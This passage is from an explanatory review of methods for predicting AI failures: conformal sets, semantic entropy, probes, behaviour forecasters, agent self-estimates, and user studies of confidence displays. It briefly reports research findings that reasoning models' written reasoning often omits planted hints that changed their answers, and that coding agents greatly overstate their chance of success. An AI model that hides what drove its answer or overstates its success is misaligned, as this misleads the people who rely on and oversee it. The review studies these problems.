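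The researchers then calculated what would happen if a person drove during the quarter of the time that the predictor rated riskiest. This improved their measure of safety by 154% compared with handing over at regular intervals for the same total time. When failure was defined more strictly, as a difference of 5° or 2 km/h, the gain was only 19%. They suspect that differences this small partly reflect noise in the recordings.

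These figures are weak evidence about crashes. The driving model was not given the route, so turning left where the human turned right counted as a failure even if both turns were safe. The calculation also assumed that the person would take over in time and drive exactly as the recorded driver had.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers whose size varies with the system's uncertainty. Developers can add it to almost any existing classifier. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, trace it to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their group in the 1990s.

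Suppose a hospital has a classifier for four diseases and wants 90% confidence. It needs a *calibration set* of patients with known diagnoses whom the classifier did not train on, and a *conformity score* that measures how well a diagnosis fits a patient. The classifier's own probability will do. With 99 calibration patients, the procedure is:

1. Record the conformity score of each patient's true disease.
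2. Sort the 99 scores and take the tenth lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. For a new patient, include every disease that scores at least 0.15.

If the classifier gives the new patient 5% for disease A, 60% for B, 10% for C and 25% for D, the set is {B, D}. For *n* calibration patients and an allowed error rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down.

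If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of their true disease is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the true disease only if that score falls in the bottom ten places, so it contains the true disease at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, although a poor one produces larger and less useful sets.

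The 90% is an average over patients and calibration sets, not the probability that this particular patient has B or D. For example, the sets might always contain the right disease for the nine in ten patients who have typical symptoms and never contain it for the rest. Bellotti and Zhao leave out this distinction when they say that a 95% set of two diseases means the patient has one of them with 95% probability.

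The difference matters when set size serves as a failure signal. Suppose a system lists a single disease for 600 of 1,000 patients and several for the other 400. If the larger sets contain the true disease 98% of the time, overall coverage is 90% even if only 85% of the single diagnoses are right. A doctor who treats a single diagnosis as 90% certain would then be too confident in the cases that seem clearest.

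The rank argument also needs the new cases to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Bellotti and Zhao describe a credit model built on existing card holders, mostly older men, and then applied to applicants who are younger and more often women. These applicants are not exchangeable with the card holders, so the guarantee does not cover them.

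### Why unfamiliar inputs are harder

The credit model is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those its designers used to build and test it. Warnings are especially valuable under shift because the system is likely to make more errors, but the failure predictor is often less reliable then too.

A classifier can be confident in a wrong answer partly because the answer and its confidence usually come from the same internal features. If it has learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, it might label a brown dog in a meadow as a cow with high confidence. A second model trained on past failures may also miss this error because it may never have seen one like it.

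Detecting unfamiliar inputs is an imperfect way to predict a classifier's errors. It raises a false alarm when the classifier is right about an unfamiliar photograph, and it misses errors on photographs that are familiar but ambiguous. Inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar are also hard to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a system to label parts of speech in newspaper text. Its confidence separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers.

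### Benchmarks under distribution shift

For a long time, one group of researchers worked on detecting errors on familiar inputs and another on detecting unfamiliar inputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared the main approaches in a single benchmark of image classifiers. The methods included estimates of a model's uncertainty, confidence scores learned by a second network, and checks on whether an input resembled the training data. The tests covered familiar images and several kinds of shift, such as corrupted images and new types of object. No method beat the classifier's own softmax confidence across the whole range of tests.

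AURC generally rises under shift, but classifiers also make more errors under shift, so the rise alone does not show that the ranking of answers got worse. Comparing methods on the same classifier is more informative, because their scores are evaluated against the same errors.

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt (2022) also found that none of the scores consistently beat softmax confidence on a separate benchmark of medical images. Methods that were better at detecting unfamiliar images were not necessarily better at detecting errors.

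*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) mixed familiar images with unfamiliar ones and counted every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. Confidence was still a strong score on its own. For a classifier with 100 labels, combining it with a separate score for unfamiliarity reduced AURC by up to 15% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits, and by up to 3% when they were similar photographs of other objects. For a larger classifier with 1,000 labels, the best reductions were 21% and 6%.

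Those figures overstate how well the combined method would work in practice, because the calculation uses the right answers to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues set the thresholds using one kind of unfamiliar image and applied them to another. They used a score out of 100 that rewards accepting right answers and rejecting everything else. The combination scored 26.0, against 24.4 for confidence alone, but it would have scored 31.9 with the ideal thresholds for the new images. The best confidence threshold was 93% on the images used for tuning and 37% on the new ones. Even if the ranking holds when the images change, a designer may therefore have set the warning threshold at the wrong level.

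When the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones, changing the classifier's training method helped more than adding a second score. With confidence as the only score, the new training method cut the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) by 14%. Some of that improvement came from fewer errors, since accuracy on familiar images rose from 77% to 82%.

How well failures can be predicted also depends on the size of the shift. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) took images that a model classified correctly and tried to predict which ones it would misclassify when the viewing conditions changed. Under mild changes, the fifth of the images with the lowest confidence contained 58% of the failures in one dataset and 36% in another, compared with about 20% for a random fifth. The paper's own risk score raised these shares to 67% and 45%. Under extreme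 changes, the ranking was close to chance. Failures were also so common under these changes that even a perfect ranking would have been of limited use. If 80% of the images fail, for example, the riskiest fifth can contain at most a quarter of the failures.

A predictor can do better under shift if its training includes shifted cases. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used classifiers that recognise attributes of a picture, such as whether a person is wearing sunglasses. They trained the failure predictor on categories that the classifiers had never seen, and tested it on yet other categories. It predicted failures better than the classifiers' own confidence did on most of the four datasets, although confidence had often done better in their tests on familiar kinds of image. The designer still has to collect labelled failures from a shift similar to the one the system will face.

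## Tests of failure predictors for language models and AI agents

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates probabilities only for the next token, given the text so far. It has no fixed list of possible answers with a probability for each, as a classifier does. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with different probabilities, although they are the same answer.

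Free text can also be partly wrong. If a ten-sentence biography gets the subject's birthplace wrong and everything else right, one confidence score for the whole text will not show the reader which sentence to check.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

One predictor that takes little compute multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Four tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 95% and 90% give the answer a probability of 62%. Longer answers score lower just because they have more tokens (twenty tokens at 90% each come to 12%), so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The average still mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that would state the same fact every time, but in a dozen different ways, gives each wording a low probability.

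Another option that takes little compute is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text and is not guaranteed to be well calibrated. A variant called *P(True)* is closer to a classifier's confidence because it compares only two labels. The model generates several answers, receives them as input, and then has to label its main answer "true" or "false". The score is the probability it gives to "true".

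Training can change whether a model's token probabilities or its stated confidence better predicts success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested a small language model on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. At first, token probabilities were the better predictor in all three settings. After training that rewarded accurate confidence, the order reversed. In the shopping tasks, stated confidence then had an AUROC of 0.85, while token probabilities had 0.43, which is worse than chance.

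### Measuring disagreement in meaning

*Semantic entropy* ignores wording and measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model makes this judgement.
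3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where *p* is the share of answers in a group:

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of *p* × ln *p*.

For example, the cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutation called KRAS G12C, but a model asked about the target may sometimes answer "G12D". Suppose that four of five sampled answers say G12C, each in different words, and one says G12D. Grouped by meaning, the answers have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if all five had different meanings. A measure that treated every wording as a separate answer would give 1.61, even though four of the answers agree.

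With five samples, the score can take only seven values, so the ranking is coarse. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples for most of their tests. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording and 0.70 for P(True). The models date from 2023, so these figures are better evidence of which method is best than of how well it would work on a current model.

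Semantic entropy is designed to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in all five samples, the entropy is 0 and the method does not flag the error. The method can also raise false alarms over trivial differences. In one of the paper's examples, the grouping step treated launch dates of "1998" and "1 October 1998" as disagreement.

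To test longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues broke biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions to which the claim would be the answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

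*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method differently. It generates 25 new versions of the whole text, sorts them by whether they support, contradict or do not address a claim, and calculates the entropy across those three groups. Oddly, a claim that all 25 versions contradict scores 0, the same as one that all 25 support.

Generating ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. Other researchers avoid generating extra answers by examining the model's internal state.

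### Reading internal activations

As a language model processes text, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. To build one, researchers collect questions with known answers, record the model's activations on each, and fit a weight to every activation so that

estimated chance of error = 1 / (1 + exp(−weighted sum of activations)).

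Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation to each answer. In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe of this kind had an AUROC of 0.69, about the same as entropy based on wording, and it did worse on kinds of questions missing from its training data. Learned predictors for classifiers also do worse under distribution shift.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains the probe to estimate semantic entropy instead of correctness, so the training data needs no answer key. But even a probe that estimates semantic entropy perfectly will miss errors the model makes consistently, because semantic entropy misses them too.

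### Forecasting behaviour from a single run

Repeated sampling takes especially large amounts of compute with *reasoning models*, which may write thousands of tokens before each answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) train a second model to predict the results of further runs from a single run.

Levy and colleagues argue that trust in an AI system depends on being able to predict how it will behave on new inputs, and that people value explanations largely because they make such predictions possible. For example, someone who knows that a lending model gives great weight to income can guess how it will treat a low earner. A reasoning model's written reasoning can mislead, even though it looks like this kind of explanation. In earlier studies that they cite, researchers planted hints that changed models' answers, and the written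 reasoning often did not mention the hints. Altering the written reasoning also often left the answer unchanged. Levy and colleagues therefore learn to predict behavior directly from data, without using explanations.

They forecast two things. The first, *rerun consistency*, is the chance that the model would give the same answer again. The researchers ran the model ten times on each question and scored each run by the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. If the model answers "true" in seven of the ten runs, each of those seven scores 6/9, or 0.67.

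*Counterfactual sensitivity* is how much an answer depends on one part of the input, such as a piece of evidence. The researchers removed that part, ran the model ten more times and calculated

sensitivity = (original rate of the answer − rate without the part) / original rate,

counting negative values as 0. If an answer appears in ten of ten runs with the evidence and four of ten without it, the sensitivity is 0.6.

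The forecaster is a copy of the reasoning model with a new output layer that produces a score. Levy and colleagues trained it on thousands of questions from three datasets: mathematical word problems, factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and artificial logic puzzles. They compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which estimated the same score from the same run without training on the task. They also tried simple internal measurements, forecasting consistency from the probability of the final answer and sensitivity from the model's attention to each part of the input. The table shows the rank correlation between forecasts and actual behaviour, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated.

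| Forecast by | Consistency, OLMo-3-7B-Think | Consistency, Qwen3.5-2B | Sensitivity, OLMo-3-7B-Think | Sensitivity, Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Internal measurement | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The trained forecaster did best in every column, with less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation of the two large models. Its lead in forecasting OLMo's consistency varied by task. On logic puzzles it scored 0.63, against 0.07 for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-5.4. On factual claims Claude scored slightly higher, at 0.61 to the forecaster's 0.58. None of the three did well on word problems, where the forecaster scored 0.14.

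The forecaster also needs training data similar to the questions it will be used on. When Levy and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested the forecaster on it, its consistency forecasts had correlations of 0.24 on factual claims, 0.01 on logic puzzles and 0.12 on word problems. Brief extra training on the missing dataset raised these figures to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19. The sensitivity forecasts transferred better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.65 before the extra training and 0.64 to 0.85 after it. In another test, the researchers adapted the sensitivity forecaster to predict whether the model would have answered differently without a planted hint. It had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for Claude and 0.67 for GPT-5.4.

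Levy and colleagues conclude that a model's written working contains information about its future behaviour that a reader cannot see. The evidence comes mainly from the consistency task, where removing the working from the forecaster's input cut the correlation from 0.57 to 0.32. On the sensitivity task, the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, although they describe the loss as substantial on both tasks.

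The forecaster takes less compute than repeated sampling but, like repeated sampling, cannot detect errors that a model makes every time. The experiments also involved no users, so they did not test whether people who saw such forecasts would trust the model more appropriately or make better decisions with it.

### Predicting failure from the question alone

All these methods work only after the model has started work on an answer. A user deciding whether to ask an AI has only the question, and may well assume that the AI will get easy questions right and struggle with hard ones.

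*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested this assumption on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. It used five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, and rated each question's difficulty by how hard people expected it to be. The models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard, but with few exceptions, there was no level of difficulty below which they were reliably correct. A model that could add very long numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Newer models declined to answer much less often than older ones and gave wrong answers instead. They were also not much more likely to decline when a question was hard.

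Studies of later models have found a modest link between human and machine difficulty. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word puzzles that about 10,000 people had solved. The rank correlation between human difficulty and the models' failure rate was about 0.3 for most of the Qwen models and just over 0.4 for GPT-5-mini and a Claude Haiku model. At a correlation of 0.42, the item that people find harder is also harder for the model in roughly 64% of pairs. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) asked people and small models to interpret deliberately confusing code. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for reasoning models, while models tuned for coding or following instructions showed no significant link.

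These correlations do not show whether newer models still fail on the easiest questions, because a model with a high correlation could still get 5% of easy questions wrong, and a model with a low one almost none.

Asking a model which questions people find hard is an unreliable alternative. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard exam questions were for students correlated at 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results. Yet *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that probes could read human difficulty ratings from the activations of 60 models. Models may therefore contain information about what people find hard that their answers do not reflect.

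A single difficulty rating may also be too crude. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with 18 scales for different demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, and its ratings closely matched those of five people. The researchers then train a simple model, called an *assessor*, to predict from these ratings whether a particular AI will answer correctly.

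For example, a small reasoning model in the DeepSeek family scored 61.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 59.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The science questions needed less reasoning but much more knowledge, so a single scale of reasoning difficulty would have wrongly ranked them as easier for the model. The same model had ability levels above 4 in three kinds of reasoning, so school mathematics problems with typical demands of 2, 1 and 0 looked well within its abilities, but it still got 9.5% of them wrong.

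Across 15 models, the assessors predicted success on individual questions better than predictors trained directly on the text. Their advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks, where the probes and forecasters above are weakest. However, an assessor gives good and bad answers to the same question the same score.

### How errors accumulate in agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, then

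chance of success = *pⁿ*.

A 1% error rate at each step leaves a 90% chance of success after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. In the preprint of their paper on demand scales, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect in tests, where ten simple sums marked as a single question are much harder to get right than one sum, even though they need no more mathematical skill.

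Real agents can often recover from mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors, the effective error rate in this example falls to 0.2% per step and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 82%. Steps also depend on one another. An agent that misunderstands the task at the start may get every later step wrong.

False alarms accumulate too. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, and the flags are independent, 63% of perfect 100-step runs will contain at least one false alarm. Single steps are also hard to judge because there are often several good ways to proceed. Many researchers therefore try to predict the outcome of the whole task.

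### Asking agents whether they will succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks. Before, during or after each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
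|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Newer models have since replaced all three, so the share of tasks solved is out of date. It is still striking how overconfident the estimates were and how little they distinguished successes from failures. Seeing the finished work did not help. Estimates made beforehand had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models, although with 100 tasks per model, each of these differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the agent reviewing it more confident. In one case, the estimate was 45% before the work because the task depended on a detail that the agent could not look up. It rose to 82% when the agent saw the code, which was wrong.

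Confidence estimates made during the work fell as it went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. They fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so a user who took falling confidence as a warning would have learned little.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally. A statistical correction to the original estimates gave much better calibration, with an average gap between confidence and success rate of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed work, which would help distinguish it from successful work, but the evidence is weak because there were so few tasks.

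Agreement between models was no more reliable a guide. Before the work began, the three models all predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Some failure predictors for agents score much higher, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can reach such scores by identifying hard tasks, even if it can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail.

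They illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk. The 10 failures and 10 successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly. In the other 18, both attempts are at the same task, so they tie and count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though the predictor can't tell which attempts at a given task will fail.

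In general, if *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same agent, then

overall AUROC = *w* × AUROC within tasks + (1 − *w*) × AUROC across tasks and agents.

In the collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, *w* was below 0.07%, so performance within tasks had almost no effect on the overall score. A predictor that used only the failure rate of other attempts at the same task had an overall AUROC of 0.945 across 80,036 attempts at programming tasks.

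Predictors that read the current attempt did much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones. In the same collection, within-task AUROC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. In another large collection, produced by a single stronger model, it stayed at about 0.50 throughout. Probes of the agent's activations averaged about 0.51. They could identify the software project the agent was working on almost perfectly, so they captured far more information about the task than about the attempt.

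Failures also seemed harder to predict in more capable agents. Among 17 models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This evidence is tentative because the comparison used only 1,000 pairs of runs across all 17 models, which also differed in other ways. One possible reason for the difference is that weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating an action that does not work, while strong agents make subtler mistakes.

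Training an agent to state its confidence better mostly improves its recognition of hard tasks. Hathidara rewarded each statement of confidence according to the eventual outcome:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns an average of 0.79 by stating 30% and only 0.43 by stating 90%, so honesty pays. On recorded runs, the AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Much of this came from simple cues, since the number of steps taken and the length of the output predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.8 by themselves. After Hathidara adjusted for those cues, the trained agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81. In live tests, the agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from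 a bad one at the same task.

How much this limitation matters depends on the decision. Someone who wants to stop a failing run early needs to know whether that particular run is likely to fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate agents with a limited computing budget. Stopping runs that an early monitor rated as risky did not increase the number of tasks solved. In one collection of runs, stopping became worthwhile only once the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to attempt worked much better. With the smallest budget in one test, agents that favoured tasks that needed little computing and had a good chance of success solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for agents that took the tasks in turn.

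By contrast, a user who gives an agent 100 different tasks and has time to check 20 of the results needs to know which of the 100 probably failed. A predictor that recognises hard tasks can help here, and the overall AUROC is the relevant measure. However, the best predictors of this kind relied on earlier attempts at the same task, which a user with a new task does not have. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached an overall AUROC of about 0.6 using only the description of a programming problem and the name of the software project. They cite a method by Chris Ge and colleagues that reached 0.79 on new tasks from the problem description alone and 0.84 with more information about the task.

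## Experiments that show users a confidence level with each answer

Researchers can score a failure predictor on recorded data, but they need experiments with people to learn whether its estimates improve decisions. In the usual design, participants answer each question, see an AI's answer with or without a confidence level, and then give a final answer.

### Scores that changed reliance but not accuracy

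Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, made their own guess, and then chose between that guess and the AI's. Half also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the AI was right about similar individuals. The researchers picked cases evenly across the AI's range of confidence, from 50% to 100%. The AI was right in 75% of these cases, and the participants' own guesses were right in 65%.

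Participants who saw no confidence scores switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the scores switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI before seeing its answer. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, but they measured behavior rather than stated trust, so strictly it is a change in reliance.

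Yet showing the scores did not make the final decisions more accurate. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, and participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, including the lowest. Participants who rejected the AI's answer because of a low score therefore usually replaced it with a worse one. High scores encouraged participants to accept good advice, but participants already agreed with the AI in most of those cases.

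The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them that their AI did not use marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. These participants followed the AI about as often as the others did, which was reasonable because their AI was almost as accurate as the version that used all eight facts (83% against 84% on ordinary cases). With 36 people in each half, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

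In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people identify objects in images blurred by noise, with help from one of three classifiers of differing accuracy. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer. Others saw all 16 possible answers, with darker green for higher confidence. The confidence display raised the odds of a right final answer by 14% when the classifier was better than people, and lowered them by 23% when it was worse. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second. The display made no significant difference when the classifier was about as good as people.

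The least accurate classifier was also the least calibrated, so its confidence levels may have misled people, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor accuracy. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, so some of its effect may have come from those rather than from the confidence levels.

### Labels that match each answer

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit. In their experiment, 184 people tried to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering a puzzle alone, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 50% of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right on about 26%. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points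 on puzzles with "calibrated" labels, but by only 2 points on puzzles with "miscalibrated" labels.

The researchers wrote the labels knowing the right answers, and called a label "calibrated" if it expressed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. This differs from ordinary calibration, which allows a system to be wrong on 10% of the answers it gives 90% confidence. The calibrated labels in this experiment were never wrong, so they were a perfect failure signal, with an AUROC of 1. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for real language models and found that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions.

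A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a system attaches a fitting label to a share *m* of its right answers and the same share of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is then also *m*. If people respond to each label as they did in the experiment, and the puzzles are otherwise alike,

average gain in accuracy = 20 × *m* + 2 × (1 − *m*).

If the labels were chosen by coin toss (*m* = 0.5), the gain would still be 11 points, because the AI's answers are useful even with uninformative labels. Realistic labels, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, would raise the gain to about 15 to 17 points, which is about 4 to 6 points more than with random labels. Perfect labels would add 9 points.

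Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels therefore appeared on different puzzles, and any difference in difficulty between those puzzles could have affected the comparison. No group saw the advice without labels, so the experiment does not show whether either kind of label is better than none.

It gives clearer evidence of how people respond to a misleading confidence label. When the AI was right but expressed low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer were far more likely to finish with a wrong answer than the right one. When the AI was wrong but expressed high confidence, participants who had started with the right answer usually kept it, though they abandoned it more often than when the wrong advice came with low confidence. Disuse, or rejecting correct advice, was the more common response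 to a misleading label, partly because participants seldom started with the right answer.

Participants rated highly confident advice as more useful than unconfident advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Their ratings depended much less on whether the label matched the answer (2.21 against 2.09). A company that judged its confidence labels by user satisfaction could therefore end up with a system that always sounds confident.

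### Scores that are too high or too low

Confidence scores that are somewhat too high or too low across the board are a more common fault than backwards labels. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. People named the right city about 65% of the time without help, and the AI was right on 70% of the photographs for all three groups in the study. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average. The researchers call the 70% version well calibrated because its average confidence equals its accuracy, which is a weaker condition than requiring each confidence level to match the success rate at that level.

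The first experiment had 126 participants, 42 in each group. They practised on 10 photographs, rated their trust in the AI and then judged 30 more photographs without learning which answers were right. A second experiment repeated this with another 126 people, but during practice the researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. These participants also received feedback on each practice answer and the AI's overall accuracy.

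| Average confidence | Told about calibration | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

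The misuse rate measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. The disuse rate looks high because it counts every correct AI answer that people did not switch to, including those that matched what they had already chosen. Put the other way round, people switched to the AI's answer on 27% of the photographs it got right when its confidence scores were well calibrated, and on 17% when the scores were too low.

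Participants relied too much on the overconfident AI and too little on the underconfident one. Each problem cut the benefit of the AI's advice by around 40%, even though the confidence scores were off by only 10 points. Without help, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed that the scores were wrong, and most of the others thought they were about right. The three groups reported similar levels of trust in the AI, so asking people about their trust would not have revealed the differences in how much they relied on it.

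Telling people about the miscalibration raised the share who recognised it to about 75%, but their decisions did not get significantly better. Those with the overconfident AI followed less of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. They could have subtracted 10 points from each score and kept using the AI, but they seem to have taken its inflated confidence scores as a sign that it was bad at recognising cities.

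The wording of the warning may have contributed. To explain overconfidence, the researchers described an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Their example of underconfidence exaggerated the gap by the same amount. The estimated effect of the warnings also comes from comparing two experiments with separately recruited participants, which is weaker evidence than comparing groups within each experiment.

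Li and colleagues conclude that developers should fix the scores rather than rely on users to correct for them, and the results support this. With well-calibrated scores, the gain of about 12 points would put people's final accuracy near 77%, higher than either they or the AI achieved alone. But every group saw some kind of score, so the experiments do not show how much of that gain came from the scores rather than from having a second opinion.

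### Probabilities compared with explanations

Developers can also show users an explanation of each answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared explanations with probabilities in two kinds of task. They first asked 27 students to find the missing panel in abstract visual puzzles. The students were right 37% of the time on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation barely changed their accuracy (49%) but made them more confident.

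In the next study, 100 students each attempted 10 of these puzzles. One group of 20 worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw an AI's answer by itself or with extra information, such as a written explanation or the AI's probability for every option. The final study used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with 80 students in four groups of 20. In both studies, the researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. *Agreement* in the table is the share of the AI's right answers that students followed, and error recovery again counts the wrong answers they corrected.

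| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Error recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation by a language model | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation by an expert | 68% | 36% | 56% |
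| LSAT questions | Probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

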